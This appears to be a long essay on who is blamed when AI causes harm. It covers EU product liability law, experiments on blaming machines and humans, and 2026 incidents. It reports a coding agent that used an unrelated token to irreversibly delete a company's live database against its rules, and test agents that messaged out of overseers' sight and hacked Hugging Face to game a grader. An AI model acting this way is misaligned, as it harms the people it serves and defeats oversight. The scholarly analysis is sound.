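In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause. The European Union has instead extended its rules on faulty goods. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

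A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If Matthias's lift injured someone, its maker could not rely on the excuse that the lift had changed its own settings.

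Manufacturers can still escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was under their control. A manufacturer's own ignorance isn't enough, and member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. So the directive covers many harms that the developer didn't foresee, but not necessarily those that nobody could have foreseen. Courts will have to decide how this applies to AI. Learning systems are known to behave unexpectedly at times, but a particular dangerous behaviour may have been impossible to discover before it hurt someone.

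Two other rules bear on scapegoating. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage. Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. That gives developers a reason to keep test results and logs, since saying they don't know why a system acted as it did would do little to rebut the presumption.

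Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't cover Moffatt's overpriced tickets or the growers' $200,000. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims over AI. A European passenger misled by an airline's chatbot would therefore have to rely on national law, much as Moffatt relied on British Columbia's negligence law.

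## Experiments on whether blaming a machine lowers the blame on people

California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously matters only if judges or jurors might otherwise accept that defence. Psychologists have studied a similar question, mostly by giving volunteers a short story in which an AI causes harm and asking how much blame each party deserves.

An experiment can show that people blame machines without showing that they blame humans less as a result. The AI would be a scapegoat only if blaming it reduced the blame on humans. To test for this, researchers have to make the AI look more blameworthy to one group of volunteers than to another, keep the humans' conduct the same for both groups, and have everyone rate the humans separately from the AI. Few experiments do all of this.

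### How readily people blame a machine

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 American volunteers a story about a potato farm whose manager, Jarvis, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. The season is either dry, so that many people fall ill, or wet, so that nobody does. Each volunteer read one of the twelve versions and rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7.

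Volunteers' blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a company, a human employee or a robot. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less. They credited all three with knowledge to much the same degree. Stuart and Kneer also let them say that the robot merely "had information" about the pollution, but volunteers didn't find that wording any more suitable for the robot than for the human. So people readily take the intentional stance towards a robot and blame it on that basis, as a defender of stance-based accountability would hope, though this doesn't show whether they are right to do so.

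Oddly, volunteers blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain prevented the harm. The difference was statistically significant only when the robot knew about the pollution, and then only just. One explanation Stuart and Kneer favour is that real harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, AI systems would make poor scapegoats for serious accidents. But volunteers rated only Jarvis, not the farming company or the robot's maker, so the experiment can't show whether the blame moved to anyone else.

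People also want to punish machines. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 US residents a story in which an AI program, a robot or a person did harm in medicine or war, and checked the results with a representative sample of 244 more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Respondents wanted to punish the machines even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (average awareness score 0.54). A significant number, however, wanted no punishment for the machines.

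On average, respondents also doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or achieve retribution, and they opposed letting machines own the assets they would need to pay compensation. These doubts about punishment fit Danaher's suspicion that punishing robots would not close the retribution gap. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) raises the related problem that punishing developers and users may not satisfy people the way punishing the AI would. The survey gives little reason to expect that either would satisfy people, although its respondents were only predicting what punishment would achieve.

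In Lima and colleagues' data, people who expected punishment to deter machines or achieve retribution wanted more of it, but those who expected it to reform machines did not. This is evidence against their suggestion that people who ask for punishment may really want reform, although respondents did think that machines could learn from their mistakes.

The survey also covered the people and companies around the machine, such as its manufacturer and supervisor. Respondents held all of them responsible to a similar degree. When the machine was fully autonomous rather than supervised, respondents held its supervisor less responsible and the other parties more. The survey doesn't show whether wanting to punish the machine led respondents to hold these people and companies less responsible overall, because the researchers never varied that wish separately.

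### Separate ratings and shares of 100%

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, came closer to testing the stronger claim. In three studies, 1,153 volunteers separately rated how much they blamed an AI system, its developer and its user, from 0 to 6. In one story, a firm's AI rejects a job applicant called Taylor. In the others, a hospital's AI decides that Taylor is not an urgent case, and Taylor waits eight hours, then either gets medication or dies.

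When the AI gave Taylor's sex or race as its reason, volunteers blamed the developer more and the user somewhat more, but their blame of the AI hardly changed. How much they blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all. The researchers classified 993 volunteers' explanations of their ratings, and 417 of these described the machine as the decision-maker or as the one to blame. After controlling for what else the explanations mentioned, these volunteers blamed the AI about 1.8 points more than the rest did, the developer 0.3 points more, and the user about the same. The 174 who rejected the idea of blaming a machine also blamed the developer slightly less, if anything.

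On these figures, blame for the AI came on top of blame for the developer. But the researchers hadn't assigned volunteers their views about machines, and some people are harsher than others. A harsh volunteer gives everyone a high score, so the AI's and the developer's scores would rise together across the sample even if each volunteer blamed the developer slightly less after blaming the AI. The researchers did try to change how volunteers saw the AI by telling some of them that it had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer, but this barely affected how autonomous they thought it was.

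In the second study, however, volunteers whose explanations mentioned neither the developer nor the user blamed the AI more and the developer and user slightly less. In the third study, such volunteers blamed the user less but not the developer, and in the first study they blamed neither less. The effect is small, but Nissenbaum's argument predicts it, since people who weren't thinking about the humans were more lenient towards them.

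Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that whether blaming an AI lowered the blame on people depended on how volunteers recorded blame. In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled pictures of African Americans as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government, and gave the AI only 8% on average. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

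In the second study, Joo made the AI seem more human in some versions by giving it a name, an age, a dog and a favourite film. The 163 volunteers rated each party's blame on a separate seven-point scale. Blame for the AI rose from 2.4 to 3.0 in the humanised versions. Blame for the company also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, but that increase may have been due to chance. In the third study, 101 people again divided 100% of the blame among the parties. Humanising the AI raised its share from 6% to 10%, while the company's share fell from 29% to 23%.

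If shares of blame have to total 100%, a larger share for the AI must reduce someone else's. The useful finding is that the company lost blame and the programmer did not. Joo suggests that a company's complex structure makes its role harder to identify, whereas a programmer is too close to the AI to disown it. That would be worrying, because companies have the most money to spend on presenting an AI as a culprit. But the evidence is weak, because Joo's third study used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. By the more usual two-sided test, a difference as large as the company's would occur by chance about 9% of the time, above the conventional 5% limit.

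Joo points to a similar inconsistency between the two measures of blame in a 2024 paper by Dong and Bocian. Their main finding was that people hold AI responsible for wrongdoing they commit themselves, but not for wrongdoing by others. The people most inclined to blame the AI may therefore be those who benefit from doing so, and onlookers may be harder to convince.

### When a driver and a car both fail

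In experiments on automated cars, blame shifts to the human driver. Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) wrote stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. The most relevant cars here have a main driver and a second driver who can override the first, and either can be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much blame and causal responsibility belonged to the human, and how much to either the car or the company that designed it.

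When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, human or machine. When the main driver failed to swerve and the second driver failed to step in, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine in each of the first two studies (786 and 382 participants). They also gave a machine that was the main driver a lower blame score for the same mistake if its backup was a person (57) than if its backup was another machine (68). Low expectations of machines don't seem to explain these differences. In an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), participants rated the humans and machines as equally competent.

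This resembles a moral crumple zone, because the presence of a human protects the machine from blame, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Across five studies, the gap in blame between human and machine when both failed ranged from about 17 points to less than 3, with the smallest gap in the largest study, of 2,000 participants. In a study where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the gap was under 4 points.

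The design has a more serious limit for the question of scapegoats, because the researchers combined the scores for the car and the company into a single "industry" score. That makes sense for predicting what a manufacturer might have to pay, but it can't show whether blaming the car would lower the blame on the company.

Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that "the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve technology" and therefore car manufacturers. "Absolve" is too strong for these results, because the machine scored between 48 and 60 in the first two studies even when a human shared control.

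### Adding a developer, or another machine

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story closer to current AI agents. A user called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. British and American volunteers rated each party's causal role and blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. Different groups read different versions, and these were their average blame scores:

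| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money | 45 | 78 | Not in story |
| User asks for money, wanting it for a political campaign | 50 | 74 | Not in story |
| User orders the hack, wanting money for a campaign | 87 | 47 | Not in story |
| User asks for money; developer skipped adequate security tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User orders the hack; developer ignored a test result | 88 | 49 | 78 |
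| User asks for money; AI described as two parts | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (tool) | Not in story |

The AI received much more blame, and the user much less, when the AI chose the crime than when the user ordered it. Each score may have reflected only that party's own conduct, rather than a transfer of blame from the user to the AI. A user who asks for money has done less wrong than one who orders a bank hack, whatever anyone thinks of the AI. Volunteers also blamed people more than AIs for the same conduct. When the roles were reversed, a man who turned an AI's vague suggestion into a bank hack scored 94 for blame. The AI had scored 74 for doing the same with a user's request.

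People seemed to see the user as less of a cause when the story also included a developer. Carro and Lagnado compared 78 people who read that the developer had skipped adequate security tests with 56 people from an earlier study whose story had no developer. The user's average causal score was 38 in the first group and 51 in the second. The AI's average scores were 73 and 80, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans.

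There are reasons to doubt this. The user's score fell by 13 points and the AI's by 6, but the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. The stories also differed in other ways. In the one with a developer, the user left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, which should have made him look worse. In the one without, he wanted the money for a political campaign, which may have had the same effect. The first study avoids the campaign problem, because its story mentioned neither a campaign nor a developer. The user's causal score in that study was 42, only 4 points higher than with a developer, and the samples were too small to reliably detect such a difference.

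The last version in the table is more troubling because it added no new human. It only described the AI as a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that carried it out, yet the user's causal score was 25 and his blame score 28, both about 17 points lower than in the first study. The scores didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so blaming the machine didn't force volunteers to blame the user less. Of all these experiments, this is the best evidence that adding a machine to the list of culprits can lower the blame on a person.

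Carro and Lagnado think that volunteers spread responsibility over more parts, leaving less for the user. The longer description may also have made him seem further from the crime. Either way, a defendant who gave an AI vague instructions might benefit from explaining its components in detail. But this user asked for nothing illegal, so his lower score may have been closer to what he deserved.

There is no similar sign that blaming the AI lowers the blame on its developer. Volunteers gave the AI 19 points more blame when it chose the crime than when it followed orders, but they gave the developer no less. The comparison is imperfect because the developer's conduct also differed, with the developer ignoring a test result in one version and skipping adequate testing in the other. Still, people seem to expect developers to know what their systems might do.

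Earlier studies differ on whether people blame the human or the machine more. Carro and Lagnado cite two on automated vehicles, from 2021 and 2025, in which people blamed the machine more, seemingly contradicting Awad and Levine. In a 2025 study of everyday AI tools, people also held the AI more responsible, while a study of mental health care from the same year found little difference. Differences between the scenarios may explain much of this disagreement. Awad and Levine's result depends on both drivers failing, and when only the machine erred, it received most of the blame. Joo's volunteers gave the AI 8% of the responsibility for incidents such as a mislabelled photo, but they could also hold a programmer, a company and a government responsible. The AI that robbed a bank on its own initiative scored 78 out of 100 when the only other option was a user who hadn't asked for a crime.

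### What people do when they can delegate

Volunteers who rate blame in a story have nothing at stake. Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl instead ran a laboratory experiment, published in 2022 as *Hiding Behind Machines*, to test whether decision-makers could escape punishment by delegating. They found that people avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

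This bears more directly on the stronger claim than most of the surveys do, because it concerns how people treat the human who delegated. But it doesn't show that anyone blamed the machine. People may punish a boss who uses a subordinate for dirty work partly because involving another person is a further wrong, which using a machine avoids. If this is the reason, a ban on blaming AI in court would not remove the advantage of delegating to a machine.

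Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied the people who delegate. Participants instructed a machine to do tasks in which cheating paid, such as reporting a die roll when higher numbers earned more money. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people requested cheating more often when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it what to do, either by choosing the examples it learned from or by giving it a general goal. This happened whether or not participants had a choice about delegating.

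The researchers also let people write instructions in ordinary language for large language models and for human agents. People didn't always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked the humans, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Warnings that forbade the particular kind of cheating made the machines comply less often but usually didn't stop them. Replacing human agents with machines therefore weakened a check on dishonest requests.

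Participants in this experiment weren't asked to blame a machine, as they were in the story-based studies, so it can't show that AI takes blame away from people. It does show why vague goals matter, such as the flower wholesaler's instruction to minimise the cost per stem. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, the user who only asked for money received far less blame than the one who ordered the crime. People who give a machine a general goal may therefore get more misconduct from it and less blame for themselves. A court that considered only the user's explicit orders would reward people for giving vague instructions.

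### From survey answers to verdicts

When people rate each party separately, they mostly blame the AI without blaming the humans less. The main exception is the user who was blamed less when the story divided the AI into two parts. When the shares must total 100%, any blame given to the AI reduces the share left for the humans. Some courts also divide blame this way, so the method isn't unrealistic.

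The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided the fault for compensation between the driver and Tesla, but set punitive damages against Tesla as a separate sum. Assigning Autopilot a share of the fault would have reduced the other shares, but not necessarily the punitive damages. How far blame is divided therefore depends partly on the questions a court asks the jury.

The verdict also offers a rough check on the car experiments. Jurors put more of the fault on the driver than on the manufacturer, as Awad and Levine would predict, but the punitive damages show that they did not excuse the manufacturer. In Tempe, only the driver was convicted of a crime. Both outcomes fit a tendency to blame drivers, but two cases are too few to confirm it, and the law and the prosecutors' choices may explain the Tempe result just as well. Jurors also hear evidence and argue with one another, while the volunteers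 in these experiments read a few paragraphs alone. The story-based studies recruited members of the public, so their results are even weaker evidence of how judges, prosecutors and regulators assign blame, because these officials have to apply legal tests and give reasons. The tribunal member in Air Canada's case, for example, rejected the airline's argument entirely.

There is little evidence beyond surveys on how customers and the wider public assign blame. Joo describes a protest at Stanford Medical Center in 2020, after a vaccine plan gave doses to only 7 of more than 1,300 resident doctors. Leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. At least 100 residents protested, and some chanted against the algorithm while holding signs that read "We don't trust them". They seem to have blamed both the algorithm and the leaders. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima and colleagues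 mention people who attacked self-driving cars after one killed a pedestrian. Those people took their anger out on the machines, but the cars' owners bore the damage.

The largest difference between these stories and real incidents is that the volunteers are given the facts. Carro and Lagnado told them that the developer had skipped adequate security tests. After a real bank hack, somebody would have to discover that, probably from records the developer held. Nissenbaum worried that people who have found a culprit stop looking for others. Asking volunteers to rate a list of suspects can't test this. A better experiment would tell half the volunteers that the AI chose the crime by itself, tell the other half only that a crime had happened, and then let everyone choose whether to spend time or money to see the developer's test records. If the first group asked for the records less often, the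 AI would be a scapegoat, even if both groups blamed the developer equally after reading them.

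## A coding agent that deleted a company's data and confessed

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why, and it wrote a confession. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to stance-based accountability in practice, because someone harmed by an AI system demanded reasons from the system itself and got them.

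### Nine seconds

The fullest account is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. When it hit a mismatched credential, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

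For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that another company's software checks to confirm that a request has permission. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting storage. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

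The volume held live customer data, and the backups seemed to have been deleted too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog.

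"I violated every principle I was given," the agent wrote in its confession. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It had not checked whether other environments used the same volume, or read Railway's documentation. It quoted an instruction never to guess and another against running destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them.

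### What each party controlled

Four companies had some control over what happened.

| Company | What it controlled | Main complaint against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model's training | Its own tests had shown the model using other people's credentials |
| Anysphere | Cursor's built-in instructions and safeguards | The safeguards it advertised did not stop the command |
| Railway | What a token allowed and how quickly a deletion took effect | One request could wipe out live data, with no way to undo it |
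| PocketOS | The project's rules, the place it kept the token and its other backups | It left a powerful token within the agent's reach and had no recent backup elsewhere |

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. He did not include PocketOS in his list of failures, and stressed that the company had paid for the best model available and given it explicit safety rules. He left the question of the model's own responsibility for a later article. Anthropic had not yet provided a comment when Live Science published *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

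Railway blamed the agent for deciding to delete the volume, but accepted part of the blame. Abdelwahab admitted that Railway's process for creating tokens made it too easy to create one with more access than the work required. He also disputed Crane's claim that every Railway token has full powers, pointing out that customers can limit a token to one project or environment. *Empty Pockets*, a critique on The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, found that even the narrowest token its writer could create allowed any action within an environment. A token created for changing live domains could therefore still have deleted live data.

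The Daily WTF also blamed PocketOS for leaving the token unsecured and relying on one company for both its data and its recent backups. Crane's own post lists earlier accidents with Cursor. In one, from December 2025, the agent kept running commands after a user told it not to run anything. The Daily WTF took this list as evidence that Crane should have supervised the agent more closely.

Anthropic had warnings too. In February it released a risk report that described its models taking risky actions without permission in coding tasks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. The American Bazaar reports that Opus 4.6 found and used other users' authentication tokens in Anthropic's tests. The agent did something very similar at PocketOS about ten weeks after the risk report.

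So there was probably no responsibility gap. Nobody intended the deletion, but it was a foreseeable kind of accident, and each of the four companies could have made it less likely. It is harder to say how much blame each deserves. PocketOS was also a victim, and the AI Incident Database lists it both as the system's deployer and as a harmed party.

### Whether the confession explains the deletion

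Crane presented the confession as evidence against Cursor, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". The Daily WTF replied that a language model can't go on the record, because it only produces plausible text from the text it is given. That text included the rules, so the agent could list them whether or not they had affected its decision. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* adds that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, so its writer would take such an abject confession as a sign that the mistake might be the user's.

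Research from 2025 supports some of this scepticism. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition from human writing but to do addition in some other way.

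A model's explanation of its answer can also omit what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions and looked for cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time.

But The Daily WTF goes too far in claiming that a model can never explain its reasoning. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey artificially activated a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. The models tested were all earlier than the one at PocketOS, but the results suggest that a model's account of itself can be partly informed but unreliable.

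The agent's confession may be right even if the agent is an unreliable witness. Someone who takes the intentional stance can work out the agent's beliefs from what it did, without its testimony. Deleting a storage volume to fix a problem in a test environment makes sense if the agent believed the volume belonged to that environment. An engineer might well have inferred this belief from the agent's commands, and could then have checked which environments used the volume. The confession was useful as a lead for that kind of investigation.

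The confession was less useful as a list of faults. The rule it quoted about destructive commands applied to git, and the agent had used a different kind of command, so it probably didn't break that rule as written. More importantly, arguably the worst thing the agent did was to look for a credential and use the token it found for something its owner never intended, and the confession leaves this out. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be cautious because some of the details came from the chatbot. A full log of what the agent wrote and did before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane's post gives only the final command and the confession.

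### Indifference or a mistaken belief

The philosophers Hannah Altehenger and Leonhard Menges have defended blaming AI systems in two papers. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024), written with Peter Schulte, argues that some AI systems can deserve blame, in the sense that their conduct reveals something about them that makes disapproval fitting. For example, a woman who steps on your foot to hurt you reveals that she is cruel, whereas one who does it because someone pushed her reveals nothing about her character.

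Altehenger and colleagues' main example compares a taxi driver with a self-driving taxi. Both care only about profit. Each comes across a man lying in a narrow lane at night and runs him over, because stopping would cause a delay and nobody is watching. They argue that if we blame the driver for not caring about the man's life, we should blame the taxi too.

On their account, an agent is blameworthy if either of two things explains what it did. One is a desire for something bad, which counts as ill will. The other is the absence of a desire for something good, such as avoiding killing people, which counts as a lack of good will. The argument therefore has two main steps:

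1. AI systems can have desires. On one theory, to desire something is to have a learning system that strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, and many AI systems learn this way.
2. The absence of a desire can explain what a system did. This requires a realistic alternative in which the system had the desire and acted differently. The taxi's designers could have given it a desire to avoid killing people, and it would then have stopped.

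The second step is meant to spare small children and animals, since nobody could easily give a rattlesnake a concern for human life. The first step doesn't depend on Dennett's intentional stance. Altehenger and colleagues say in a footnote that many AI systems fairly obviously have desires on that view, so they argue from stricter theories. To an objection much like Courtenage's, that a machine can't be responsible for a character its designers gave it, they reply that a ruthless person is ruthless however they became that way. The origin of someone's character may make punishing them unfair, but the kind of blame they defend doesn't justify punishment anyway.

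The PocketOS agent showed no sign of ill will, since it was trying to fix a fault. Whether it lacked good will is harder to judge. If it believed the volume held only test data, that mistake may explain the loss, as when a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle. But someone who cared enough about the customers would have checked before doing something irreversible, so acting on a guess might itself show too little concern.

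To choose between these explanations, we would need to know whether the agent noticed the risk and went ahead, or never considered it. The confession can't settle this, because "I guessed" is a claim about the agent's earlier state, and models often get such claims wrong. The token is better evidence of a lack of good will, because using someone else's key without asking shows disregard for their permission, whatever the agent believed about the volume. But the agent may have assumed it was free to use anything in the project's files.

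### What blaming the agent achieved

An agent can deserve blame even if blaming it is pointless. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, therefore ask what purposes blame serves and how far blaming a machine can still serve them. They set retribution aside because they doubt both that making the guilty suffer is good in itself and that blame can harm current AI systems. They think blame has several other uses, which the PocketOS case roughly tests.

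One use of blame is to change the wrongdoer's behaviour. Altehenger and Menges say this would work on an AI system only if it registered the blame and then changed, either by learning from it or because people reprogrammed it. Crane's question led to neither. A model like Opus 4.6 doesn't retrain itself during a conversation, and a new session normally starts without memory of the last one unless the user or the software has saved notes. PocketOS could add a rule about deleting storage, but the agent already had a rule against guessing.

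Altehenger and Menges expected an AI system to be easier to correct than a person in one respect, because weakness of will wouldn't stop it from acting on what it had learned. The PocketOS agent could quote its rule against guessing but had guessed anyway, which looks a lot like weakness of will. But Altehenger and Menges were discussing lessons a system has already learned, and a rule in its instructions may affect its behavior less than training does.

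Anthropic can train later models to be more careful. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of test results for one such model, gives rates of destructive behaviour in coding sessions of 40–48% for Opus 4.6 and 18–25% for the newer Mythos Preview. The testers wrote part of the models' output in advance, so these figures don't show how often either model is destructive in ordinary use. This kind of improvement doesn't require any agent to confess. The problem hasn't disappeared, however. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

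A second use of blame is to start a conversation about what went wrong. Altehenger and Menges doubted in 2024 that language models could take part in one, because they couldn't explain or justify their decisions. But they argued that people could still have the conversation among themselves, as they do about the crimes of long-dead slaveholders. People did so here, and as a result Railway now delays deletions requested through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions on its website, so that customers can undo them. Crane's detailed complaints about Railway probably contributed more to this change than the agent's list of its own faults.

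People can also blame to protest on behalf of victims, or to signal that they share the victims' values. PocketOS's customers might have welcomed such blame from a stranger. But if Crane blamed the agent, it could sound like an excuse, because the customers had paid his company to look after their bookings. In Kiener's terms, Crane was owed an answer and also owed one to his customers. The agent's reasons could be part of his answer, but they couldn't explain why PocketOS had no recent backup elsewhere.

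Finally, Altehenger and Menges point out that blame helps us adjust our relationships. If an AI system that plans a household's staffing starts neglecting the job, its owners can stop relying on it, as they might with a careless butler. PocketOS could take away the agent's access to live systems, but it would also do that with a faulty tool. The same is true of grounding Sparrow's aircraft.

### The confession and the token

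Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming an AI system may help the real culprit escape, but they offer three replies. The benefits of blame are only a provisional reason to blame the system, and the risk of letting someone escape can outweigh it. Some cases may have no human culprit. And blaming the system may sometimes be worthwhile even if a culprit might escape, for instance when a victim needs support at once and the culprit isn't there to confront.

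The second reply doesn't apply to PocketOS, where several companies bore some responsibility. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, complains that most headlines described an AI gone rogue and that the confession encouraged this. Brinsa prefers a duller explanation, that the agent's rules prohibited the deletion but the token permitted it. Live Science and Gizmodo both put the confession in their headlines, but Live Science also explained the token and the backups, and Crane used the confession to draw attention to Cursor's safeguards.

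If the confession helped anyone avoid blame, it was probably PocketOS. The confession describes a customer who gave clear instructions and an agent that ignored them, but it leaves out who had stored the token where the agent could find it. We can't tell how much this influenced readers, though The Daily WTF, at least, was not persuaded.

Some officials would rather avoid talk of guilty agents. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, promised in September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, records later showed that it had done what people told it to do. That doesn't fit the PocketOS case, where nobody told the agent to delete anything and it broke at least one of its written rules. But Brinsa notes that the agent never went beyond the access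 it had. To explain the deletion fully, an investigator would need to examine both the agent's reasons for deleting the volume and the access that let it do so.

### Grok's apology

A few months earlier, an apology from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had come closer to replacing one from the company. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

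On 1 January 2026, Grok's account posted that it deeply regretted making a sexualised image of two young girls and that xAI was reviewing the matter. According to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026), a user had asked for the apology, and xAI itself had said nothing for days. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* criticised Reuters, CNBC and other outlets for headlines saying that Grok had apologised and was fixing its safeguards.

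Orland (2026) reports in *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* that within 24 hours of the apology, Grok's account also dismissed the complaints in a message signed "Unapologetically, Grok". Orland argues that neither post should count as an official statement, because such models tend to tell people what they want to hear. But Grok refused when a well-known humorist on X asked it to take back the apology and insult its critics, Ars Technica reports.

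Even a sincere apology from Grok could not have done what people needed from xAI, because Grok had no power to carry out the review it announced or to decide what images xAI would let it make. Orland argues that treating Grok as its own spokesperson lets xAI avoid responsibility. This is a problem for Altehenger and Menges's third reply. xAI's silence made it natural to confront Grok instead, but Grok's answer also gave news outlets an apology to report while xAI stayed silent.

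The apology didn't protect xAI for long. Governments around the world objected to the images, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. In mid-January, X announced that Grok would stop making images of real people in a state of undress where such images were illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

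## The AI break-ins of 2026 and the missing human intent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted this. But many of the agents recognised that the break-in was outside their task and went ahead anyway. The agent at PocketOS, by contrast, may have been wrong about what it was deleting.

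### An attack based on a false belief

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another.

The most detailed outside account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that the agents had been told to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, so many of the agents had no chance of succeeding this way.

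About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They found working login credentials on the internet, took control of some of the company's servers and copied private data. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

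The agents' reason for the attack rested on a mistake. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified flaws. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag. Most of the attackers seem to have hoped that Hugging Face's servers held information about this grader or records of earlier attempts at the tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

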